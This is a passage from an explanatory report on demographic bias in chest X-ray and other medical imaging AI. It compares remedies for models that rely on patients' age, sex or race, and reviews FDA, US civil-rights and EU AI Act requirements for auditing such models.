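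*Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* reports partly conflicting results. Six vision-language models tested on three X-ray collections also showed gaps by age, but their results were more equal by sex and race. The models did worse on collapsed lungs without a chest drain, so they seem to have learned to rely on the drain, as older networks did.

### What a local check has to cover

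If an audit finds a model fair, that result holds for the patients, threshold and model version tested. Haoran Zhang, one of the lead researchers on the 2024 study, told Trafton that hospitals should evaluate outside models on their own data and train their own models when they have enough data. Locally trained models still need to be audited. *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification* (2025) found that further training on chest X-rays widened the age and sex gaps in all but one of the models it compared.

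The main obstacle is the number of patients. By the earlier calculation, a hospital needs about 320 sick patients in each group to distinguish a gap of 6 or 7 points from zero, and collecting that many could take years for a rare finding. Pooling data from several hospitals is faster but can produce gaps that exist at none of them. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, 40 of 117 classifiers had a significant racial difference in AUROC across all patients, but none did within either of the two hospitals that recorded race. All the Hispanic test patients came from Boston, and most of the Asian ones came from Stanford. Hospitals that share an audit should therefore report results for each hospital separately.

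A model's fairness may need to be checked separately in different units of the same hospital. Schrouff and colleagues trained a model on the records of patients in a hospital's general intensive care units to predict who would stay longer than three days, then tested it in the same hospital's cardiac units. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was about 7 points in both. But patients aged 45 to 64 were among the groups with lower accuracy in the general units and among those with higher accuracy in the cardiac units, a change the hospital would have missed if it had tracked only the size of the gap.

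Yang and colleagues recommend continuously monitoring each group's results and clinical outcomes. Confirmed diagnoses can take months to arrive, but a hospital can immediately compare its patients' ages and the features of their images with the original test data. If either changes, for example after the hospital buys a new scanner, it has a reason to repeat the audit, although the change wouldn't show which group was affected or by how much.

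## If an audit finds reliance on an attribute, should it be removed, and can it be?

When an audit finds that a model relies on a patient's age, sex or race, the developer can try to remove that information, change how the model uses it, or leave the model alone. The choice depends on whether the attribute should inform the diagnosis, which researchers dispute, and on how well the remedies work.

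### Two views of what a diagnosis may depend on

On one view, patients whose images show the same signs of disease should get the same diagnosis, regardless of their demographics. In *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) say this concern motivates attempts to hide demographics from models, though they doubt that hiding them helps. The concern is most serious for race. Race is a social category, so its link with a disease in hospital records may reflect income, discrimination or access to care. A network that learned the link would let the effects of unequal care influence new diagnoses.

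The other view is that age and sex help predict risk, and that doctors are right to use them. Petersen and colleagues give the example of breast cancer, which is far more common in women. A classifier that flagged the same share of men and women would be wrong about many of them. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point about Alzheimer's disease, for which age is a recognised risk factor. Training a network to ignore age would discard useful information, and if the network can't judge age from a brain scan, the developer may need to provide the patient's age as an input.

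Removing an attribute can harm the group that the removal was meant to help. In the heart failure example, the network that uses age misses more than half of the younger patients who are sick. Suppose a developer replaces it with the network that does not use age and keeps the threshold at 50%. Among 1,000 younger patients, the new network finds about 21 more of the sick but wrongly flags about 38 more of the healthy, so it makes about 17 more errors. Among 1,000 older patients, it misses 45 more of the sick and wrongly flags 32 fewer of the healthy, so it makes 13 more errors.

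A threshold of 50% treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. If missed cases are worse, the hospital can lower the threshold accordingly and keep the information about age. As long as the probabilities are correct, this minimizes expected harm in both groups. But the network that uses age would still miss a larger share of sick younger patients than of sick older ones, and someone who holds the first view could object to that whatever the total harm. The advantage of using age also disappears at the second hospital, where the disease is equally common at all ages.

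### Hiding the attribute does not guarantee equal treatment

Petersen and colleagues distinguish between a model whose prediction stays the same when only the patient's group changes and a model whose features have the same distribution in every group. Equal treatment calls for the first kind of model, but most removal methods are designed to produce the second.

The difference matters when one group arrives at hospital earlier in a disease. Suppose sick patients in group A arrive earlier and have signs with an average strength of 1, compared with 2 in group B. To give sick patients in both groups the same distribution of features, the encoder has to represent a typical sick patient from A in the same way as a typical sick patient from B. A patient from A and a patient from B who both have signs of strength 1 would then get different features and probably different risk estimates, which is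 the unequal treatment that removing the group difference was supposed to prevent.

Matching features across groups can also hide real uncertainty. If breast or fat tissue obscures disease in some patients, a model should be less confident about them, but matched features would force its confidence to be similar in both groups.

Petersen and colleagues see a possible advantage in encoding demographics. A network could learn from images the physical differences that matter for diagnosis, and represent them on a continuous scale instead of sorting patients into the categories in their records. This might help it diagnose mixed-race or nonbinary patients, whom those categories describe poorly. They call this view highly idealised, and nothing guarantees that a real network would learn only the relevant differences. They conclude more firmly that encoding an attribute is not in itself a fairness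 violation.

### The remedy depends on where the link comes from

In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones and colleagues describe three ways an attribute can become linked to a diagnosis, and give an acceptable and an unfair example of each.

| Source of the link | Acceptable example | Unfair example | Remedy for the unfair case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease rates | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Racial groups have unequal access to the skin clinic that supplied the images | Collect more data, rebalance it, or remove the attribute |
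| How the disease looks | Breast density differs between men and women | Regions refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of disease | Collect better data |
| Labels | Doctors consider age when diagnosing osteoporosis | Labelling software reads reports in one language less accurately | Relabel the images by one consistent policy |

If a difference in disease rates between groups is real and stable, some researchers recommend ordinary training, because the model should learn the difference. In that case, removing the attribute only makes the model's predicted probabilities less accurate.

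A difference that comes from how a hospital collected its data needs another response. If patients of one racial group can reach a skin clinic only when a lesion already looks alarming, the clinic's records would show a higher cancer rate in that group, and a network trained on those records would overestimate the group's risk elsewhere. Collecting images from the patients who couldn't reach the clinic solves the problem directly. Resampling the existing images so that the disease is equally common in each group is a cheaper substitute.

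When the labels are biased, removing the attribute can hide the bias without correcting it. If doctors have missed many sick patients in one group, a network that can't tell the groups apart spreads that error across both. The groups' error rates then look equal, but the estimated risk of disease is too low for everyone, and only better labels can correct it.

Jones and colleagues stress that the acceptable and unfair examples of each kind look identical in a dataset, so telling them apart requires outside knowledge, such as how patients reached the clinic. They suggest imagining an unbiased hospital and asking whether the link would still exist there, which resembles Jabbour and colleagues' definition of a shortcut. A single dataset can also contain both acceptable and unfair links. For example, older patients in it may have more heart failure for biological reasons and also because of how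 doctors refer them. Jones and colleagues knew of no image-analysis method that could keep one link and remove the other.

Later experiments only partly support the advice in the table. For *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones and colleagues trained 660 networks on chest X-rays, skin photographs and images of the retina. They introduced each kind of bias in one group by dropping patients to change disease rates, corrupting images or changing labels, then tested the networks on unaltered data. Adversarial removal, which trains an encoder to hide the attribute, raised accuracy for the affected group only when its images had been corrupted and the attribute was easy to read. It gave little benefit when disease rates or labels had been changed, and it substantially lowered accuracy for both groups when the attribute was hard to read.

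*No Fair Lunch* had suggested removal mainly when disease rates differ between groups, and was doubtful about it when the disease looks different between groups. The results did not match that expectation. However, corrupted images resemble the output of a faulty scanner more than a difference in anatomy, and the planted biases were simpler than real ones. The experiments give little reason to prefer adversarial removal to rebalancing when a dataset has skewed disease rates.

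### Separating sex from disease in the features

A February 2026 benchmark by Müller and Berens compares rebalancing with several removal methods. One of its three tests is demographic and involves detecting effusion in CheXpert with the 95% sex skew described earlier. The other two use handwritten digits and an artificial noise pattern in retinal scans.

Their encoder reduces each X-ray to four numbers. Two feed a head that predicts effusion and the other two feed a head that predicts sex. To keep information about sex out of the effusion pair, training minimises

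loss = prediction error + λ × dependence between the two pairs

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They tried three measures of dependence. Distance correlation is high if images that are far apart on one pair also tend to be far apart on the other. Mutual information measures how much one pair reveals about the other, and an additional network has to estimate it during training. Maximum mean discrepancy compares the distributions of the two pairs. They also tested gradient reversal, which uses a single set of features.

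The table gives the AUROC for detecting effusion when effusion had no link with sex in the test data and when the link was reversed. The last column shows how often a simple classifier could identify a patient's sex from the features the model used to detect effusion. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Training method | AUROC, no link | AUROC, reversed link | Sex identified |
|---|---|---|---|
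| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Gradient reversal | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Gradient reversal and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 61% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.74 | 0.49 | 82% |

Rebalancing alone did almost as well as the best methods on both test sets. It took about 2 minutes to train, compared with 52 for mutual information. This fits Petersen and colleagues' view that balanced training, targeted data collection and checks for biased labels are more promising than removal.

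Maximum mean discrepancy may have done poorly because it compares distributions, and two identical copies of the same numbers have the same distribution. The penalty can therefore be zero even when one pair can be predicted exactly from the other. Müller and Berens themselves suspect that the measure is sensitive to how the features are distributed.

The table also shows that a model can encode sex less without relying on it less. The classifier identified sex about equally well after rebalancing and after gradient reversal, but reversing the link lowered the AUROC by 0.04 after rebalancing and by 0.19 after gradient reversal. Adding gradient reversal to rebalancing made sex harder to identify, yet the drop in AUROC grew from 0.04 to 0.13, although this comparison is uncertain because the combined method's results varied considerably between training runs. A developer who chose a method by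 how well it hid sex could easily choose one that left the model still relying on it.

### Resetting the disease rate in each group

A model's output can also be corrected without changing its features. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, start from the fact that ordinary training fits each group's scores to the disease rate in that group. If the rates differ because of a spurious correlation, the scores will be too high in one group and too low in the other. The remedy is to adjust both groups to a common rate:

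new odds = old odds × (odds at the common rate / odds at the group's training rate)

The heart failure network that uses age gives an older patient a 57% risk and a younger patient with the same sign an 18% risk, or odds of 4/3 and 2/9. In training, the odds of disease were 2/3 for older patients and 1/9 for younger ones. Adjusting both groups to a common rate of 25%, or odds of 1/3, halves the older patient's odds and triples the younger patient's. Both become 2/3, a risk of 40%, which is correct at the second hospital.

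Kina and Petersen studied chest drains rather than demographics. In their training data, 75% of the images with a collapsed lung showed a drain, and most of the images without a collapsed lung did not. They measured AUROC for patients who fit this pattern and for patients who did not. They estimated their adjustment from validation images, separately for patients with and without a drain.

| Model | Patients who fit the pattern, before and after | Patients who go against it, before and after |
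|---|---|---|
| Network trained on CheXpert | 0.995 → 0.73 | 0.23 → 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP, frozen encoder | 0.89 → 0.76 | 0.57 → 0.87 |
| MedImageInsight, frozen encoder | 0.90 → 0.73 | 0.64 → 0.90 |

In the first result, the features did not change, so the network must have encoded signs of a collapsed lung all along. With the two frozen encoders, the models ended up doing better on patients who went against the pattern. The adjustment may have gone too far, or a collapsed lung may be harder to see once a drain has begun to re-expand it. The test set also had only 100 images. If they were split evenly, each AUROC is based on 25 sick and 25 healthy patients, and the margin of error around 0.73 is about 0.14.

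Applying this method to demographics would raise two problems. First, the hospital has to know each patient's group when it uses the model. That is easy for age, but for race it would mean applying different formulas to Black and White patients, which many people who want race out of diagnosis would oppose. Kina and Petersen also propose a training penalty that avoids this problem by bringing the groups' average scores together among patients with the same diagnosis. Second, with either approach, if disease rates really do differ between groups where the hospital uses the model, treating them as equal makes the probabilities wrong.

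### Distorting images to hide demographics

In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) tried a method that needs no demographic records. They randomly rotated, slanted, shrank and warped the training images, rotating chest X-rays by up to 90 degrees. The distortion is meant to disrupt the shapes and proportions that reveal a patient's demographics while leaving the disease recognisable. A hospital can also apply the method to a finished model by averaging its predictions for 12 distorted copies of each image.

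Unlike Kina and Petersen, they tested demographics directly, using 194,359 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and ten findings. Networks trained and tested on distorted images were worse at recognising race. Their AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.83 for Black patients and from 0.94 to 0.71 for Asian patients, but barely changed for sex, from 0.992 to 0.986.

Wang and colleagues report that distorting the training images reduced the gaps in the diagnostic networks' error rates by 5% for race, 14% for age and 22% for sex, although the absolute changes were small.

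| Attribute | Gap in error rate, ordinary training | Gap in error rate, distorted images |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 5.5 points | 5.2 points |
| Age | 20.8 points | 17.9 points |
| Sex | 2.7 points | 2.1 points |

The 95% confidence intervals overlap almost completely, and the gaps in AUROC by age and sex grew slightly. The pattern also fits poorly with the proposed mechanism. Distortion hid sex the least, yet the gap by sex shrank by the largest proportion. Race became much harder to recognise, but its gap hardly moved. The networks may have improved for another reason, such as the greater variety of training images.

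They also used 1,195 brain scans from ADNI to detect Alzheimer's disease, and the gap in error rates fell from 27 to 13 points by age and from 26 to 18 points by sex. But neither attribute was significantly linked to Alzheimer's disease in that dataset, so a demographic shortcut would have helped the networks little. The smaller gaps are therefore weak evidence that distortion removed such a shortcut.

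### Why the remedy needs its own audit

Removing an attribute changes the model, so the original audit no longer applies. A simple probe may miss an attribute that a stronger one can still find, as happened with sex in RAD-DINO's features. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* reduces this risk by training five probes of three types on data reserved for this purpose, but another probe might still find an attribute that all five miss.

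Probes are also not enough to test a remedy, because the benchmark shows that a model can encode an attribute less and still rely on it. Some reliance may remain, as it did after the two-stage training of Jabbour and colleagues, so the developer should repeat the tests that revealed it, such as ranking patients against the skew.

The auditor also needs each group's results before and after the change, because a gap can close when the model gets worse for the group it served better. Petersen and colleagues describe this "leveling down" as a known effect of forcing error rates to be equal. The auditor also needs to check calibration, because in the study by Yang and colleagues, networks with smaller gaps tended to give probabilities that were less comparable across groups.

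Removing one shortcut can also make a network rely on another. Müller and Berens warn of this, citing earlier work on COVID-19 models in which several features of the image revealed where it came from. An audit that covers only the removed attribute would miss the new shortcut.

A remedy that worked in the developer's data may fail at another hospital. Suppose the features have the same overall distribution in men and women, and the disease then becomes more common in women. The two distributions will differ again because a larger share of the women are now sick. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* proves that features avoid this problem if they are matched between men and women separately among sick and healthy patients, provided that the images of sick and healthy patients in each group look the same as before. That guarantee no longer holds if the new hospital uses a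 different scanner or its patients arrive at a different stage of disease.

Removing demographic information does not necessarily protect patients' privacy. Askari and Golnari tested whether an attacker could tell that a patient's images had been part of the training data. Removing linearly encoded information about age, sex and race narrowed the gaps between age groups in missed disease but left this privacy risk unchanged. The risk depended more on the type of head (the classifier trained on the image features) and how long it was trained. With RAD-DINO's features from CheXpert, the attack had an AUROC of 0.69 against a linear head and 0.91 against a small neural network, although the two heads diagnosed disease about equally well.

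## What checks are required and carried out before a model is used on patients?

In the United States, the FDA decides whether a manufacturer may sell diagnostic software, and civil-rights law limits how hospitals use it. In the European Union, the AI Act adds to existing medical device law. None of these rules requires anyone to test whether a model relies on patient demographics.

### What the FDA recommends

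The main US document is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft that sets out what manufacturers should submit when applying to market a device that uses AI. The draft is not binding, and it uses "should" only to mean that something is recommended. The FDA listed finalising it as a second-tier priority for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that this is a top priority for fiscal 2027. The document was therefore still a draft in October 2026.

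The FDA warns that a model may wrongly use demographic information, or something correlated with it, because one group was more likely to have the disease in the training data. It adds that such correlations are especially hard to notice when the test data share them.

Manufacturers are advised to measure and report performance separately by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, hospital and imaging equipment. Test data should generally come from different hospitals than the training data, and the FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. If users can choose between thresholds, the manufacturer should report each group's results at every threshold. These steps make comparisons of error rates between groups more trustworthy, but they don't test whether the model relies on patient demographics to make a diagnosis.

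The results may also be imprecise, because a manufacturer needs only "reasonable numbers" of patients from a group unless it makes a specific claim about that group. Those numbers may be too small for a statistically reliable result, so a manufacturer could follow the recommendation and still miss a large gap.

The FDA also warns about software that rejects poor images before they reach the model, because the rejected images may be the difficult cases. These rejections can hide a gap between groups. Suppose the software rejects 20% of sick patients' images in one group and 5% in the other, and in each group the model misses 20% of the sick patients whose images are accepted. A comparison of accepted images alone would show no gap. Counting every rejected image as a failure, as the FDA suggests for a worst-case check, gives failure rates of 36% and 24%.

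Most AI imaging products reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. For these products, the FDA generally doesn't require a plan for monitoring performance after sale, although it encourages manufacturers to watch for changes in patient demographics and disease rates. Manufacturers can also get advance permission for specified changes to a model under the FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), but an audit of the original version would not cover the updated one.

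### The US civil-rights rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A rule issued in 2024 applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". The law firm DLA Piper (2024) explains that the term covers any tool, automated or not, that a provider uses to support clinical decisions, and that the rule binds every provider that receives Medicare payments. The ban on discriminating through such tools took effect on 1 May 2025, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* (2025).

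The text, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, also gives providers a continuing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use "input variables or factors that measure" one of the protected characteristics. Providers must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify.

The duty to identify tools is poorly suited to imaging models. A formula that estimates kidney function from a blood test and the patient's race has race as an input variable, but a chest X-ray network receives only an image. Read literally, the duty might not cover such a network, even if the network infers the patient's race and uses it. The general ban would still apply, but it doesn't specify how a hospital should discover the problem. The rule doesn't require performance results for each group or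 a test of whether the model relies on demographic information.

A rule change under a related law may weaken Section 1557's ban on race discrimination. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a new rule from the US health department under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin, but not by age or sex, in federally funded programmes. The department will no longer use disparate impact, meaning unequal effects of a seemingly neutral practice, to determine discrimination. One example of disparate impact is a network that misses more disease in Black patients without anyone intending it. Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, but it is a separate law, so the change doesn't settle what Section 1557 prohibits.

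### The EU AI Act

The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could affect health or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The Act does not prescribe a method. Measuring how strongly age predicts the diagnosis in the training data would fit this duty well, but simply counting the patients in each group might too. The instructions for use must also give the system's performance for specific groups "when appropriate".

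These duties do not apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. Diagnostic software generally falls under the later date because EU law treats it as a medical device.

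The duties may also shrink before then. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the European Commission can now stop parts of the AI Act from applying to a product where they overlap with similar requirements in another EU law. A summary on Mondaq, written before the amendment was adopted, lists medical devices among the sectors this could affect.

The amendment also changed the rules on using sensitive data to look for bias. EU privacy law restricts the processing of special categories of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin and health but not age or sex. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that a new Article 4a lets developers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias, but only where "strictly necessary". They must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not work, and must limit reuse of the data, protect them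 and delete them once they have corrected the bias. Lawmakers rejected the Commission's proposal for a looser test of necessity. But they did extend the exception to developers and users of other AI systems, as Lewis Silkin reports.

The table compares the three sets of rules.

| Rules | Position in December 2026 | Results for each group | Test of reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft, not binding | Recommended | Not requested |
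| Section 1557 rule on decision support tools | In effect since May 2025 | Not required | Not required |
| EU AI Act, for AI in medical devices | Due to apply from August 2028 | Required in the instructions "when appropriate" | Not required |

### How researchers usually look for bias

Research practice is close to what the FDA recommends. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) examined 467 papers, 145 of which used images. Group fairness, which compares groups of patients, appeared in 93% of the papers. Most of those compared performance measures such as the share of sick patients found. Only 4% considered individual fairness, which includes checking whether a prediction changes when the patient's sex or race does.

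Papers on deep learning often tested whether a model could predict a sensitive attribute, which shows whether the model encodes the attribute but not whether it relies on it for diagnosis. Liu and colleagues found that most attempts to explain the cause of a bias were inconclusive. Race or ethnicity featured in 56% of the papers and sex or gender in 52%, but age in only 30%. This focus poorly matches the risk in chest X-rays, where the strongest natural skews are by age. Two-thirds of the papers used only public datasets, and all of them used past data, so they give little information about how products perform in hospitals today.

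In *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*, a systematic review of US imaging AI, Ojukwu, Mamah and colleagues (2026) included 27 studies and report that several found worse performance for minority patients, particularly Black and Hispanic patients. The review can't establish how common racial gaps are among products on sale, because of problems with how studies were selected. One passage allows narrative reviews and AI that does not use images, but another excludes both. Ojukwu and colleagues also say they excluded studies that didn't evaluate FDA-cleared imaging tools, yet they included the 2021 underdiagnosis study, which tested research networks. Other included studies concern waiting times in emergency departments and how often patients receive a prostate scan.

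### What manufacturers disclose

Two of those 27 studies examined what the public can learn about authorised devices, and both found poor reporting of demographics. One, a 2024 scoping review by Muralidharan and colleagues, covered 692 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023. Only 3.6% of the authorisation documents reported patients' race or ethnicity, and 81.6% did not report patients' age. These figures cover only public documents, and a manufacturer may have given the FDA more than it published. A device with no published results for a group may still work well for that group.

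The FDA's draft would improve disclosure if manufacturers followed it. It recommends that public summaries describe the demographics of the training and test data and compare them with those of the intended patients, but manufacturers may leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The manufacturer's private submission should describe the model in enough detail for a competent specialist to build an equivalent one. The FDA can therefore see far more than a hospital deciding whether to buy the product.

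### An audit as a procedure

Rules for reporting results by group don't specify what else to look for or who should act on a problem. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), a different team from the one that wrote the scoping review, address this in *The medical algorithmic audit* by adapting a general method for auditing algorithms to medicine.

1. **Scoping.** The auditors state what the system is for, which patients it should serve and what effect it should have on their care.
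2. **Mapping.** They trace how the system fits into care, list the ways it could fail and rank these by risk. For this they use failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering.
3. **Collecting materials.** They gather the system's documentation, earlier evaluations, descriptions of the data and, where possible, the data and the system itself.
4. **Testing.** They look for patterns in the system's errors, compare its performance between groups, and change the inputs deliberately to see what makes it fail.
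5. **Reflection.** They decide how to reduce each risk, report what they found and plan the next audit.

Mapping could be the most useful stage for the heart failure network in the earlier examples. Once the auditors learned how family doctors choose which younger patients to refer to the heart clinic, they would have reason to suspect, before testing any images, that the link between age and disease differs at the clinic. They could list "misses heart failure in younger patients" as a possible failure and choose tests for it. If they confirmed the problem, the developer might retrain the network, and the clinic might require a doctor to review every younger patient the network classified as healthy.

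The procedure includes comparisons between groups but doesn't specify a test that isolates reliance on demographics. Auditors could add one at the testing stage, for example by editing a patient's apparent age in the image. *The medical algorithmic audit* makes auditing a joint responsibility of developers and users, which is sensible because the developer knows how it trained the model, and the hospital knows its patients and how they come to be there.

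### Who could run each audit

The table shows the access needed for the audits described in earlier sections. "By agreement" means the developer or a hospital would have to share something it normally keeps private. "On request" means the regulator would have to ask the developer for materials or results.

| Audit | Access needed | Hospital | Outside auditor | Regulator | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
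| Comparing error rates | Yes-or-no outputs, diagnoses, patient attributes | Yes | By agreement | On request | Yes |
| Ranking patients against the skew | Numerical scores, diagnoses, patient attributes | If the product shows scores | By agreement | On request | Yes |
| Editing a patient's apparent age, sex or race | Ability to run the model on new images, and an image generator | With specialist staff | By agreement | On request | Yes |
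| Gradient heat maps | Model weights | By agreement | By agreement | On request | Yes |
| OSCAR | Model weights, and balanced data for training two more networks | By agreement | By agreement | On request | Yes |
| Probing | Features, patient attributes | By agreement | By agreement | On request | Yes |
| Removing an attribute from the features | Features, diagnoses, patient attributes, and the head's weights to test the actual product | By agreement | By agreement | On request | Yes |
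| Auditing the training data | Training images, labels, patient attributes | By agreement | By agreement | On request | Yes |
| Shortcut testing | Training data, patient attributes, training method, computing power | Rarely practical | By agreement | On request | Yes |

Without the developer's help, a hospital can run mainly the audits at the top of the table. Of these, editing images tests reliance most directly, but it needs an image generator that the hospital has checked. Ranking patients against the skew takes much less work but requires a numerical score for each patient, and some products show only a flag. A hospital could ask for access to the scores when it negotiates the purchase.

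The developer can run every audit in the table on its own data, but it has a commercial interest in the result. An outside auditor has less of a conflict of interest but usually depends on others for the model and patient data. A regulator could resolve much of this by asking the developer to run a specified test. The FDA already reserves the right to request additional information needed to evaluate a submission. It could ask for shortcut test results without holding the training images, although it would have to trust that the developer had run the test properly.

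### Missing records and privacy

A "yes" in the table assumes that the patients' attributes are on record. Hospitals almost always know a patient's age and usually know their sex, but records of race are often incomplete. Under the FDA's draft, a manufacturer without demographic data should explain why they are missing, why the evaluation is adequate without them and how it has controlled the resulting risk.

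Even moderate gaps in the records can make a result hard to interpret. Suppose a hospital has 100 Black patients with a disease but has recorded race for only 79 of them, about the same share as in MIMIC-CXR. The model misses the disease in 16 of the 79, or 20%. If it missed none of the other 21 cases, the true miss rate would be 16%, and if it missed all of them, it would be 37%. The extremes are unlikely, but patients with incomplete records may well differ from the rest, for example because they arrived as emergencies.

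An auditor could fill in missing race data by predicting race from the images, but this would create sensitive records that the patients had not provided. It could also bias the audit, because the patients whose race a model predicts incorrectly may be the same patients on whom the diagnostic model performs differently from the rest of their group. Recorded attributes can also be inconsistent. The FDA notes that a manufacturer and a hospital may both have a field called "sex", but one may use it for sex at birth and the other for self-reported sex.

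In Europe, the conditions in Article 4a further complicate audits by race. A developer must show that synthetic data would not be enough, and it has a good argument for this because synthetic patients need checking against real ones. The duty to delete the data is harder to reconcile with good practice, because a developer that deletes race records after correcting a bias can't use them to check the next version of the model, or to investigate if the gap returns at another hospital.

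Some audits can run without moving patient records. A developer can send the model to each hospital, which can compare error rates on its own patients and return only the number of sick patients and missed cases in each demographic group. This also keeps the hospitals' results separate. In very small groups, a count of one or two patients could still identify someone.
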